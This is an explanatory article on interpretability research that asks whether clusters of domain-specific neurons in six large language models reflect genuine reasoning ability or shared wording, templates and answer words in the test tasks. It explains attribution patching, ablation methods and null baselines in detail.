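# Whether neuron-level modularity in language models reflects task structure or task competence

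## What does it mean for a language model to have modules made of neurons?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts what comes next. It has neuron-level modularity if tasks in the same domain, such as formal reasoning, rely on shared neurons, and tasks in different domains rely on largely different ones. Ordinary language models aren't designed this way, so any such modularity comes from training. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, reported that six large models have it, with divisions that match those neuroscientists have drawn in the human brain.

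A claim that a model has a module for social reasoning can be wrong even when the measurements behind it are sound. The neurons that seem to serve social reasoning may carry it out, or they may respond to similarities among the test questions, which exist whether or not a model can answer the questions.

### Neurons and activations

The language models discussed here, like nearly all current ones, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. A stack of layers then revises those vectors; the six models that Han and colleagues analysed have between 40 and 88 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector for a verb can include information about its subject several words earlier. The feed-forward part, also called the multilayer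 perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a score for every possible next token.

A neuron, here, means one hidden unit in the feed-forward part. If x is the vector that enters, neuron i in the simplest version computes

z_i = f(a_i · x)

and the feed-forward part as a whole adds the following to the token's vector:

z_1 b_1 + z_2 b_2 + … + z_n b_n

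The vectors a_i and b_i are learned in training, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The number z_i is the neuron's activation. The vector a_i determines what the neuron responds to, and b_i determines what it contributes when it responds. Newer models, including these six, multiply two terms to get z_i, but the output step is the same. The smallest of the six, Mistral-Small-24B, has n = 32,768 neurons in each of its 40 layers, or about 1.3 million in total. The largest has about 2.5 million. The model computes a new activation for every neuron at each token.

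Anyone with the model's weights can record any activation z_i while the model runs, or replace it with a different number that the remaining layers then use. Ablation means replacing the activations of chosen neurons with zero, a mean or their value on another input, and measuring the effect. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the plural version and 0 on the singular. If a researcher sets the activation to 0 on the plural version and the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", the neuron affected the choice.

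Unlike a region of the brain, a group of neurons in a transformer has no location beyond its layers. Shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their vectors, doesn't change the sum above. Some language models, called mixtures of experts, are built with separate compartments and a router that sends each token to a few of them, but none of the six has this design. A module at the level of neurons is therefore only a list of neurons produced by someone's analysis, so that analysis needs checking.

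### Selective, needed, and needed for one domain alone

The claim that certain neurons "are for" social reasoning can mean several things. The weakest version is selectivity, which means that the neurons' activations are different, typically higher, when the input belongs to that domain. Recording the activations is enough to establish this. A stronger version is necessity, which means that the model gets worse at social tasks when someone overwrites those activations. The strongest version is that the model then gets worse only at social tasks.

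None of these claims follows from the one before. A neuron may reliably distinguish "keys" from "key" even though no later layer uses the difference to choose the verb, in which case it is selective but not necessary for choosing the verb. Or a neuron may be necessary for social tasks only because it is necessary for every task, for example because it helps the model follow the instruction at the top of the prompt. Claims of necessity are fairly common in this literature. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes work in which suppressing particular neurons degraded a model's recall of facts, and other work in which deactivating neurons degraded its command of one language. For a model to be modular, the strongest claim must hold, at least approximately, for more than one domain.

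Neuropsychologists have long used the double dissociation as a standard of evidence for modularity. In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs task A and spares task B, while damage to another part does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the usual example, that lesions in Broca's area impair the production of speech and lesions in Wernicke's area impair its comprehension. Either half of the pattern alone is much weaker evidence. If damage impairs arithmetic and spares grammar, arithmetic may just be the harder task and the first to fail in any damaged system. Finding other damage that impairs grammar and spares arithmetic rules out that explanation.

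People with different impairments can provide the same kind of evidence even if they have no known lesion. *Dissociations between developmental dyslexias and attention deficits* reports 28 participants who had dyslexia but normal attention, and 27 who had an attention deficit but read normally. It concludes that neither condition underlies the other.

Selectivity can be a misleading sign of modularity, as an experiment in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) shows. They trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on eleven cognitive tasks. They then compared two tasks with no computational requirements in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with the softplus activation function, 74% of the units specialised in one of the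 two tasks, and ablating the two specialised groups gave a clear double dissociation, 0.59 on the paper's index. In networks with the tanh activation function, 30% of the units still counted as specialised, but the index was 0.00 because the collateral damage from ablation outweighed any selective effect. Recording activations alone would have revealed these task-specific units but not their failure to work as modules. Saha and colleagues could separate the same two tasks when they ablated combinations of units instead of single ones, so neuron-level modularity is a narrower property than modularity in general.

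Han and colleagues give an informal double dissociation in a language model. They asked Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, how a rubber band left for days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the highest-scoring 5% of language neurons to zero, the model still got the physics right (a weaker restoring force, a less complete return to its original length), but its grammar was broken and some words were malformed. When they set the physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. This is one question to one model, and the researchers offer it only as an illustration, separate from their systematic ablations.

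Even a clean double dissociation does not quite prove that modules exist. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a classical literature in which double dissociations emerged in distributed systems, including connectionist networks, that had no separable components in any strong sense. This warning applies with some force to language models because they are also connectionist networks.

### The four domains

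The domains come from neuroscience. *Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) describes a nearly two-century-old debate over whether the mind is a set of specialised components or a general-purpose device whose parts each take part in many activities. A small area of the brain can contain both specialised and general-purpose parts. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) scanned individual people and found one set of subregions engaged quite specifically in language, surrounded by a domain-general set.

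Regions of this sort are by now routine to find. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* presents a 14-minute scan that picks out, in a single person, the regions engaged in understanding language, in theory of mind (reasoning about what others think and feel) and in demanding thought of any kind. For reasoning about the physical world, Han and colleagues rely on Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016), in *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*. They assembled 46 tasks on this basis:

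| Domain | Brain network | Tasks | Example, with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | 8 | "The actresses" → stand; "The actress" → stands |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | Multiple demand network | 20 | 132 − 129 = → 3; 130 − 129 = → 1 |
| Physical reasoning | Intuitive physics network | 9 | a hollow rubber duck dropped in the bath → floats; a heavy iron chain dropped in a pool → sinks |
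| Social reasoning | Theory of mind network | 9 | Ali just won the competition → joyful; Ali just lost it → sad |

Each example is a minimal pair, meaning two slightly different inputs, an original and an alternative, with different correct answers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked which brain network many of the 46 tasks engage. The assignment of tasks to domains is therefore a hypothesis, though a reasonable one.

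### Two explanations for the same clusters

Suppose an analysis produces a list of important neurons for each task, and the lists for the social tasks are similar. There are two possible explanations.

Task competence is a model's ability to give the right answer because it responds to the feature that determines that answer. One of the social tasks asks whether Ali is Wei's boss or Wei's subordinate, given either "Ali gives orders to Wei" or "Ali gets orders from Wei". The wording hardly changes, but the direction of the orders determines the answer, and a competent model responds to that direction. If it uses the same mechanism for other questions about people, the same neurons will appear in the lists for those questions.

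Task structure is what the test materials share, whether or not a model can solve them: vocabulary, templates, answer words and the kind of contrast between the two items in each pair. A model that detected these features but couldn't use them to solve the tasks might still produce similar lists of neurons for tasks that look alike.

The social tasks all mention people and feelings, and they all call for inferring a mental state, though the moral judgement tasks fit that description only loosely. Shared subject matter and shared inference therefore both predict a social cluster, so finding one doesn't favour either explanation. A test of statistical significance doesn't help, because it only rules out chance, and the grouping isn't due to chance under either explanation. High accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. A model might prefer "joyful" after "won" because the words often appear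 together in its training text, without inferring how Ali feels. Subject matter and inference may also both contribute to the same cluster.

### The salmon in the scanner

A case with the same materials but no ability would separate the explanations. This is one use of a null baseline, a system or dataset that lacks the claimed property. Researchers apply the same analysis to it to see what results they get without that property.

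The best-known null baseline in neuroscience comes from a dead salmon, which Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned with fMRI in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. For a social reasoning task, they showed the salmon fifteen photographs of people in social situations, for ten seconds each with rests between, and asked it to determine what emotion the person in the photograph was experiencing. They then compared the signal during photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides space. Sixteen voxels passed the usual threshold of p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

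With 8,064 tests at that threshold, we would expect about eight false positives by chance alone. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at much looser thresholds. Leaving out such a correction was a common mistake. In the later journal version, they counted the 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* that reported this type of analysis and found that 193 of 260 had used a correction, so about a quarter had not.

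The demonstration works because the salmon clearly could not have been reading faces, so the analysis's result had to come from something else, in this case noise. A language model gives practically the same activations every time it receives the same prompt, so an analysis of one is more often misled by real structure in the inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its small demonstration uses BERT, an older language model from Google, with all its weights randomised, so the network had learned nothing. Given the network's internal vectors for 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier could still tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones at a nontrivial rate, because random weights pass along information about which words went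 in. According to the paper, correcting for multiple tests fixes only the easy cases. In the harder ones, an effect is large relative to chance but no larger than a randomised network would give.

Han and colleagues used a different kind of null baseline. They ran their analysis on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that fails most of the tasks, and found only a weak version of the pattern.

### If the clusters were an artefact

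Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks compute, and much of it would have to be reinterpreted if clusters like these came from the test materials. Han and colleagues propose using language models to predict which brain network a new task will engage in people, and tracing how language neurons pass a problem to reasoning neurons. Both proposals assume that the lists identify neurons by the computations they perform. If the lists instead reflect vocabulary and templates, a prediction about a new task will depend on how the task is worded. Their broadest suggestion is that brains and language models arrived at the same division because intelligent systems tend to be organised that way. It would lose most of its support, since the match would be between brain networks and the phrasing of test questions.

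The ablation results would still be true of the prompts the researchers tested, but we could no longer assume that they hold for other prompts. Suppose a developer disabled a model's "social reasoning neurons" to stop it from working out what its users believe. The model's scores might fall on short questions about Ali and Wei, yet it might still work out users' beliefs in an ordinary conversation.

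## How do attribution and ablation find neurons specific to a domain?

For each of 46 tasks, Han and colleagues listed the neurons that do most to make a model prefer the right answer. On average, the lists for two tasks from the same domain overlapped about four times as much as the lists for two tasks from different domains. To check that the models depend on the listed neurons, they replaced those neurons' activations and measured how many answers became wrong.

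### Choosing the questions

The 46 tasks contain about 49,000 minimal pairs. The smallest task, on whether one person is helping or coercing another, has 204 pairs, and the largest, on singular and plural forms of made-up nouns, has 2,664. Usually only a small detail changes within a pair, such as one number in a sum, "all" for "some" in a syllogism, or one operator in a short program. But in seven of the nine physical tasks, the whole scenario changes, as when a rubber duck in a bath becomes an iron chain in a pool.

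Han and colleagues kept a pair only if the model answered both versions correctly. They also dropped a task for any model that got both versions right on fewer than 60% of pairs. Guessing independently on the two versions would give 25%. Of the 46 tasks, 45 met this 60% threshold for at least three of the six models, and 29 met it for all six. Only Qwen2.5-72B met it on the remaining task, multiplying and dividing three numbers written out in words. OLMo-2-32B met it on the fewest tasks, 35. The average share of pairs with both answers right ranged from 81% in physical reasoning to 85% in formal reasoning.

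### Estimating what a neuron contributes

Activation patching measures a neuron's contribution directly. A researcher runs the model on the original input, replaces the neuron's activation with its value on the alternative input, and measures how much the logit difference changes. The logit difference is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative answer. For "The keys on the table", this is the score for "are" minus the score for "is". If patching a neuron lowers the difference, that neuron was raising the score for "are" relative to "is".

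Every replacement requires another run of the model, so testing every neuron this way is far too slow. The smallest model has 1.3 million neurons, so a task with 1,000 pairs would need 1.3 billion runs. Longer prompts require even more runs if we count each neuron separately at each token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) put that count at 2.7 billion for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

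Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. Han and colleagues took the method from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. To derive it, let m(z) be the logit difference on the original input when one neuron has the activation z and the later layers respond accordingly. Let o be the neuron's activation on the original input and a its activation on the alternative. Patching then lowers the logit difference by exactly

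m(o) − m(a)

If m is close to a straight line between o and a, its slope at o is enough to predict its value at a:

m(a) ≈ m(o) + (a − o) m′(o)

Rearranging gives the estimate:

m(o) − m(a) ≈ (o − a) m′(o)

The right-hand side is the neuron's score, which is the original activation minus the alternative activation, (o − a), multiplied by the gradient m′(o). The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the neuron's activation rises. Two forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, give o and a for every neuron. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives every m′(o). The estimate therefore takes three passes per pair instead of more than a million.

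In the example about the keys, neuron A has an activation of 2.0 on the original and 0.5 on the alternative, with a gradient of 0.4. Neuron B has activations of 3.0 and 0.0, with a gradient of 0.01.

A: (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6

B: (3.0 − 0.0) × 0.01 = 0.03

Neuron B distinguishes "keys" from "key" twice as strongly as neuron A, but its score is a twentieth of A's because its activation hardly affects the choice of verb. If the neurons were ranked by their activations alone, B would come above A.

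A neuron's score is the product of its activation difference and its gradient. Swapping which input in a pair counts as the original reverses the sign of both, so the score stays the same if the gradient is about the same on both inputs. A neuron that responds to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs gets a positive score either way. Han and colleagues add up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, so such a neuron gets a high total, while one that helps on half of the pairs and hurts on the other half ends up near zero. Kramár and colleagues average absolute values instead, which prevents this cancellation. The signed sum seems better for finding neurons that have the same effect throughout a task.

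We can also patch in the other direction, by running the model on the alternative input and restoring the neuron's original activation. The formula is the same, except that the gradient comes from the alternative input. Han and colleagues describe their score both ways in different places. The direction matters only to the extent that the straight-line assumption fails, because then the two gradients can differ.

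### How accurate is the estimate?

The estimate is exact if m is a straight line. If m curves, the largest part of the error is usually

½ (o − a)² m″(o)

where m″ measures the curvature. For neuron A, a curvature of 0.1 would put the estimate of 0.6 off by about 0.11. The error grows with the square of the change in activation, while the estimate itself grows only in proportion to that change. Pairs that differ a lot are therefore harder to estimate than pairs that differ a little.

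In an early test, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The test scored connections between parts of the model rather than neurons, and ranking connections by these estimates still recovered known circuits better overall than an established method that used true patching.

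The accuracy of attribution patching for neurons depends heavily on the point of measurement. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and true effects in two Pythia models, with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The median error was about 35% in both models when they measured neurons before the nonlinear function f, but only 4.3% and 6.2% when they measured after it. Han and colleagues measure after f, using the activation z_i that the layer multiplies by the output vector b_i, and the path from there to the token's vector is linear. Zhang and Wang conclude that plain attribution patching is good enough for neurons measured at this point.

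I wouldn't carry those percentages over to the six large models unchanged.

The Pythia models are much smaller, and the test changed one token in each prompt. The physical tasks change a whole scenario, so the activations probably shift more and the estimates may be less accurate.

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching can miss components that matter because of saturation or cancellation. Saturation occurs when o lies where a function is flat and a does not, so the slope at o is near zero even though patching would have a large effect. They saw this mostly in attention. Cancellation occurs when a neuron can affect the answer one way directly and the opposite way through later layers. A small error in either effect can then bring the estimated total close to zero. They recommend actually patching the highest-scoring components, which removes false positives but does not recover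 components the estimate missed.

Errors like these would probably not create modularity where there is none. Random errors would put wrong neurons on every task's list, which would reduce overlap most between tasks that truly share neurons. Errors would be a problem if they depended on the test materials, for example if the same template produced the same errors in several tasks.

### Which neurons get onto a list

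Han and colleagues compute scores only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They discard any pair whose two inputs have different numbers of tokens, so that the positions line up. For each task, they select the highest-scoring neurons with positive scores, up to 0.1% of the model's total, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for using neurons as the unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they looked for the smallest set of components that could account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they used neurons than when they used the numbers in the feed-forward part's output. They attribute this to the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately and so favours putting distinct features in distinct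 neurons, whereas the output mixes them. With a refined version of the gradient method, about 200 neurons accounted for the behaviour almost completely. A list of 1,311 or more is therefore probably longer than needed for a task as simple as agreement, and many of the neurons on it probably contribute little.

The lists also omit many neurons that a model depends on. A neuron with the same activation on both inputs scores zero, however much the model depends on it. This could exclude neurons that help the model follow the instructions or answer in the right format. Neurons active only at earlier tokens are also left out, because the method scores only activations at the last token. For example, a model may detect that "keys" is plural when it processes that word, and attention then carries the result to the last token, but the neurons that detected the plural get no score for it. Each list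 therefore contains the neurons that carry the difference between two answers at the last token. Two domains could share many general-purpose neurons without any of them appearing in both lists.

### Comparing the lists

Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across the six models, this overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

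These percentages can be converted to counts of shared neurons. If two lists of n neurons have s in common, the index is J = s / (2n − s), so s = 2nJ / (1 + J). For lists of 1,311 neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means about 300 shared neurons, and 3.0% means about 76. A task therefore shares roughly 23% of its list with another task in its domain and 6% with a task outside it.

Two lists of 1,311 neurons drawn at random from the model's 1.3 million would share one or two, an overlap of about 0.05%. Tasks from different domains share 76, almost sixty times as many. "Largely different" is a fair description of their lists, but the lists aren't independent, and the overlap alone isn't enough to tell what the shared neurons do.

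Han and colleagues tested the gap between 12.9% and 3.0% with a label permutation test. They shuffled the domain labels among the 46 tasks 10,000 times, so that an arithmetic task might count as social, and recomputed the difference between the two averages each time. Differences as large as the original essentially never came up (p < 0.0001). They were right to shuffle the labels of tasks rather than of individual overlaps, because each task appears in 45 pairs and those pairs aren't independent.

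The permutation test takes the four domains as given. To see whether the domains would emerge from the overlaps alone, the researchers linked each task to the five tasks with the most similar lists, then repeatedly merged the closest groups until four were left. They compared these four groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index. This index looks at all 1,035 pairs of tasks and counts those that both groupings put together:

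adjusted Rand index = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

"Observed" is that count, "expected" is its average for random groups of the same sizes, and "maximum" is its highest possible value, taken as the average of the number of pairs that each of the two groupings puts together. Identical groupings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The result was 0.78, which is between the 0.81 that would come from moving only three of the twenty formal tasks into the physical group and the 0.75 that would come from moving four. So the recovered groups are close to the domains but not identical to them. The researchers fixed the number of groups at four in advance, so the clustering could not have shown that three or seven fit the overlaps better.

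The results are similar across six models from four families: Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Large-123B. Overlap within domains is 3.5 to 5.9 times the overlap across domains, depending on the model. The ranking of task pairs also tends to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.70. The clusters are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model. The similarity is weaker evidence about what causes the clusters, because all six models answered the same questions.

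All four groups of neurons are most common in the same layers, the middle and late ones. Only language neurons are also common in the early layers.

### What happens with longer lists

The top 0.1% is an arbitrary cutoff, and the degree of modularity depends heavily on it:

| Share of neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Within/cross ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
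| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The difference stays significant at every cutoff (p < 0.0001), but the ratio falls from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues suggest that longer lists include neurons that are less specialised and shared by many tasks. They add that some of the fall is mathematically unavoidable because large sets drawn from a limited pool are bound to overlap.

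The second reason explains only a little of the fall. Two random lists, each with 5% of a model's neurons, would overlap by about 2.6%. Subtracting this from both figures in the last row leaves 11.5% and 7.6%, a ratio of 1.5. Most of the fall must therefore come from real sharing between domains. The modularity is concentrated in the few thousand highest-scoring neurons for each task and is much weaker in the tens of thousands ranked below them.

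### Ablating one task's neurons during another task

The scores are estimates, so Han and colleagues tested them by intervening. They replaced the activations of the neurons listed for one task, the source, while the model worked on a different task, the target. Suppose the source is addition and the target is solving equations. The model gets "19*u + 14 = 413", whose answer is 21, but the neurons on the addition list receive the activations they would have for "19*u + 14 = 337", whose answer is 17. If the model no longer prefers 21, it was relying on some of the addition neurons to solve the equation.

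The experiment covered all 2,070 combinations of a source task and a different target task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from different domains. Both kinds of ablation replace the same number of high-scoring neurons, so the amount of damage to the network can't explain the difference.

This result follows partly from the overlaps. If two tasks have 300 listed neurons in common, ablating one task's list also ablates 300 of the other's highest-scoring neurons. The ablations mainly add evidence that the scores were right and that the shared neurons affect the answers.

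The averages conceal large differences between domains:

| Domain | Overlap within | Overlap with other domains | Drop within the domain | Drop on other domains' tasks from ablating this domain's neurons | Drop on this domain's tasks from ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
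| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

(Drops are in percentage points.)

Language comes closest to a clean double dissociation. Ablating language neurons lowers performance by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by half a point on tasks in other domains, while ablating other domains' neurons barely affects performance on language tasks. Formal reasoning has the largest within-domain effect, and physical reasoning is less clearly separate from the other domains.

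The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the ablations are compatible with a module but don't establish one. Social tasks share significantly more neurons with one another than with other tasks (p = 0.017). But ablating social neurons lowers accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9 points. That drop isn't significantly larger than the one on non-social tasks (p = 0.074), or than the one that ablating other domains' neurons causes on social tasks (p = 0.146). Having few tasks doesn't fully explain this, because language has only eight tasks to social reasoning's nine, and its results are clearly significant in both comparisons.

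Formal reasoning also has the most influence on the headline figures, because the averages give every pair of tasks equal weight and the twenty formal tasks form 190 of the 290 pairs within domains. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within domains would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9, and the average overlap would be 11.4% instead of 12.9%. The pattern still holds, but 25.9 points overstates the drop in each of the three domains other than formal reasoning.

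Longer lists of neurons make the ablation results less specific to a domain, as they do the overlaps. Han and colleagues repeated the ablations at each cutoff in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% raised the drop within domains from 18.3 to 43.0 points, but also raised the drop across domains from 2.0 to 16.6. They chose the wider cutoff for the rubber band question so that the damage would be visible in a single written answer.

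### Three replacements for an activation

The choice of replacement value affects what an ablation measures. The ablations above are counterfactual. They replace each neuron's value with its value on the alternative input, so the neuron carries information that points to the wrong answer. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average value over a collection of texts, so the neuron no longer carries information about the current input. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, as if the neuron had been switched off.

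Zero may be a value that the neuron rarely takes, and the later layers may respond badly to an unfamiliar input even if the neuron had no part in the task. Averages can cause the same trouble, because a combination of averages may never occur in practice. Han and colleagues prefer counterfactual ablation for this reason, since its values come from a real input. They compared all three methods in Qwen2.5-32B, with these drops in percentage points:

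| Domain | Counterfactual: within / other domains | Mean: within / other domains | Zero: within / other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In all three kinds of ablation, a domain's neurons matter more to its own tasks than to others, so the pattern isn't an artefact of one kind. But the effect is much larger with counterfactual ablation, which lowers scores within a domain by 18.3 points, averaged over the four domains, compared with 4.5 for mean ablation and 5.0 for zero ablation.

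Counterfactual ablation can cause an error when mean ablation of the same neurons does not, because its effect can be larger. Suppose the logit difference is +1 on the original input and −1 on the alternative, and the ablated neurons account for 60% of that gap of 2. Counterfactual ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.2, to −0.2, so the model favors the wrong answer. If the neurons' average activations lie halfway between their values on the two inputs, mean ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.6, to +0.4, and the model still favors the right one.

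The smaller drops are more relevant to whether a model needs these neurons. Removing the information in the top 0.1% of social or physical neurons lowers Qwen2.5-32B's scores on related tasks by less than four points, so the model keeps most of its ability in those domains without them. The large counterfactual drops show only that false information in these neurons is often enough to change the answer.

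Mean and zero ablation do not use the alternative input, but the neurons they ablate were still selected using the minimal pairs. So none of the three methods tests whether the pairs themselves determined which neurons were selected. Han and colleagues addressed this separately by comparing the clusters with the similarity of the prompts' wording and by running the same analysis on GPT-2.

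## What in the tasks themselves could produce the clusters?

Tasks in the same domain tend to have similar vocabulary, templates, answer words and edits (the changes that turn the original input of a minimal pair into the alternative). Any of these similarities could put the same neurons on two tasks' lists. Han and colleagues found that the wording of the prompts recovers the four domains much less well than neuron overlap does. But they report no control, in the paper or its supplement, that matches templates, answer words or edits across domains.

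The examples they published give an idea of how much the tasks in each domain have in common:

| Domain | Common templates | Common answers | Common edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | a sentence to complete (all 8 tasks) | a singular or plural form (5 of 8) | singular for plural (5 of 8) |
| Formal reasoning | a sum ending in "=" or "equals" (8 of 20); a short Python program (5 of 20) | a number (13 of 20) | one number in a sum or equation (9 of 20) |
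| Physical reasoning | two solved examples, then a new scenario (7 of 9) | a property label, such as "floats" (7 of 9) | the whole scenario (7 of 9) |
| Social reasoning | two solved examples, then a new scenario (3 of 9); "Do you think that … or …?" (3 of 9) | something good or something bad (6 of 9) | a word or two (6 of 9); the whole scenario (3 of 9) |

### Shared wording and templates

Seven of the nine social examples mention someone called Ali. Minimal pairs ensure that a neuron that merely responds to "Ali" can't be responsible for the social cluster, because the name appears in both versions of the question and the neuron therefore scores zero. Shared wording can still have an indirect effect. A neuron's gradient depends on the rest of the prompt, so the same template could make the same neurons influential in several tasks.

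Templates are most uniform in physical reasoning. Seven tasks give two solved examples and ask for the physical outcome in a third scenario. In the task about light, the examples are wet peat moss, with the answer "absorbs", and a window pane, with the answer "reflects". The model must give the answer for charcoal. It could do this by working out which example charcoal resembles more and copying that example's answer. The same strategy would work for floating, melting and breaking. Neurons that help with comparing and copying could therefore appear on all seven lists even if they have nothing to do with physics.

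Three social tasks, one on emotions and two on norms, also give two solved examples. If the template matters, these three should overlap more with the physical tasks than the other six social tasks do. Han and colleagues don't report this comparison, but it could be made from the overlaps they already computed.

### Shared edits

Only neurons that respond differently to the two versions of an input can score, so the edit between the versions largely determines which neurons are listed. In three of the four logic tasks, the premises stay the same and the question changes from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" In one example, the premises are "U or W" and "not U". W follows from them in both versions, so a neuron that is active because W follows gets no score. The neurons that score respond to "right" and "wrong", or to the resulting choice.

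The two physical tasks that Han and colleagues adapted from existing benchmarks have the same limitation. One asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and its alternative version asks which is harder. Bricks stack better in both versions, so neurons that represent this fact may be missing from the list. If the kind of edit matters, these two tasks should overlap unusually strongly with the three logic tasks, even though they belong to a different domain.

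In social reasoning, many edits replace something good with something bad, such as whether Ali wins or loses, lauds or shames Wei, or makes Wei feel better or worse. A single feature for whether the event is good or bad would be enough to choose "joyful" over "sad", "proud" over "ashamed" and "moral" over "immoral". Neurons that encode this feature could link six of the nine social tasks, even in a model that never inferred what anyone was thinking.

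### Answer words and the last token

Han and colleagues score neurons at the last token of the prompt, where a neuron in one of the model's last layers can affect the answer almost directly.

The model scores a word w by multiplying the last token's final vector by a vector u_w for that word. If we ignore later layers and a final rescaling step, the gradient for a late neuron is

m′(o) ≈ b_i · (u_original − u_alternative)

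where b_i is the neuron's output vector and the two u vectors belong to the two answers. The neuron's score is then approximately

(o − a) × b_i · (u_original − u_alternative)

The second factor is large if the neuron promotes one answer over the other. It doesn't depend on how the model worked out which answer was right.

A neuron that promotes plural nouns can score highly on two different language tasks. In one, "these" requires "men" and "this" requires "man". In the other, "two" requires the plural of a made-up noun and "one" requires the singular. The model must be competent for the neuron to score highly, because the neuron has to be more active when the plural is correct. But the model may detect "these" and "two" with entirely different neurons, so the tasks may share only the final step of producing a plural. Ablating the neuron would then lower accuracy on both.

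How likely shared answers are to explain the clusters depends on the domain. In arithmetic, a neuron that promotes all numbers equally gets no score, since it raises "21" and "17" by the same amount, so it would have to favour particular numbers or digits. Shared answers are a less likely explanation in physical reasoning, where a neuron that favours "floats" over "sinks" need not favour "melt" over "freeze". They are more likely in language, where the choice between singular and plural recurs in five tasks.

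Those five tasks could even account for the whole language cluster. They form 10 of the 28 pairs of language tasks. If those 10 pairs overlapped by 26% and the other 18 by only 1%, the average would be 9.9%, the figure Han and colleagues report.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested five models on a different selection of tasks: five on linguistic form, such as grammar and word meaning, and five that need reasoning or knowledge. The tasks on linguistic form had little overlap with one another. However, the parts of a model that performed one of these tasks could perform the others better than they could perform the reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the tasks on linguistic form may share some mechanism. The comparison with Han and colleagues is also indirect, because Hanna and colleagues measured the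 overlap of connections between components instead of neurons. Their result is at most weak evidence that the language cluster depends on the choice of tasks.

### What shuffling the domain labels can exclude

A low p-value in the permutation test means only that the overlaps are related to the domain labels. Similar materials could still explain the overlaps, because tasks in the same domain tend to have similar materials. A shuffle would nearly always split the seven physical tasks that share a template across different labels, which would remove any effect of the template along with any effect of shared computation. More shuffles would make the p-value more precise but wouldn't separate the two effects.

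The wording of the prompts could produce the clusters. When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by prompt wording, using nothing from inside the six models, the clusters matched the domains better than chance under two measures of similarity (p < 0.001). A clustering can therefore pass a permutation test without any task competence.

A better version would shuffle labels only among tasks with the same template. Ten tasks give two solved examples, and of these tasks, seven are physical and three are social. There are 120 ways to choose which three count as social, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. A significant result would mean that the physical and social tasks differ even when the template is the same.

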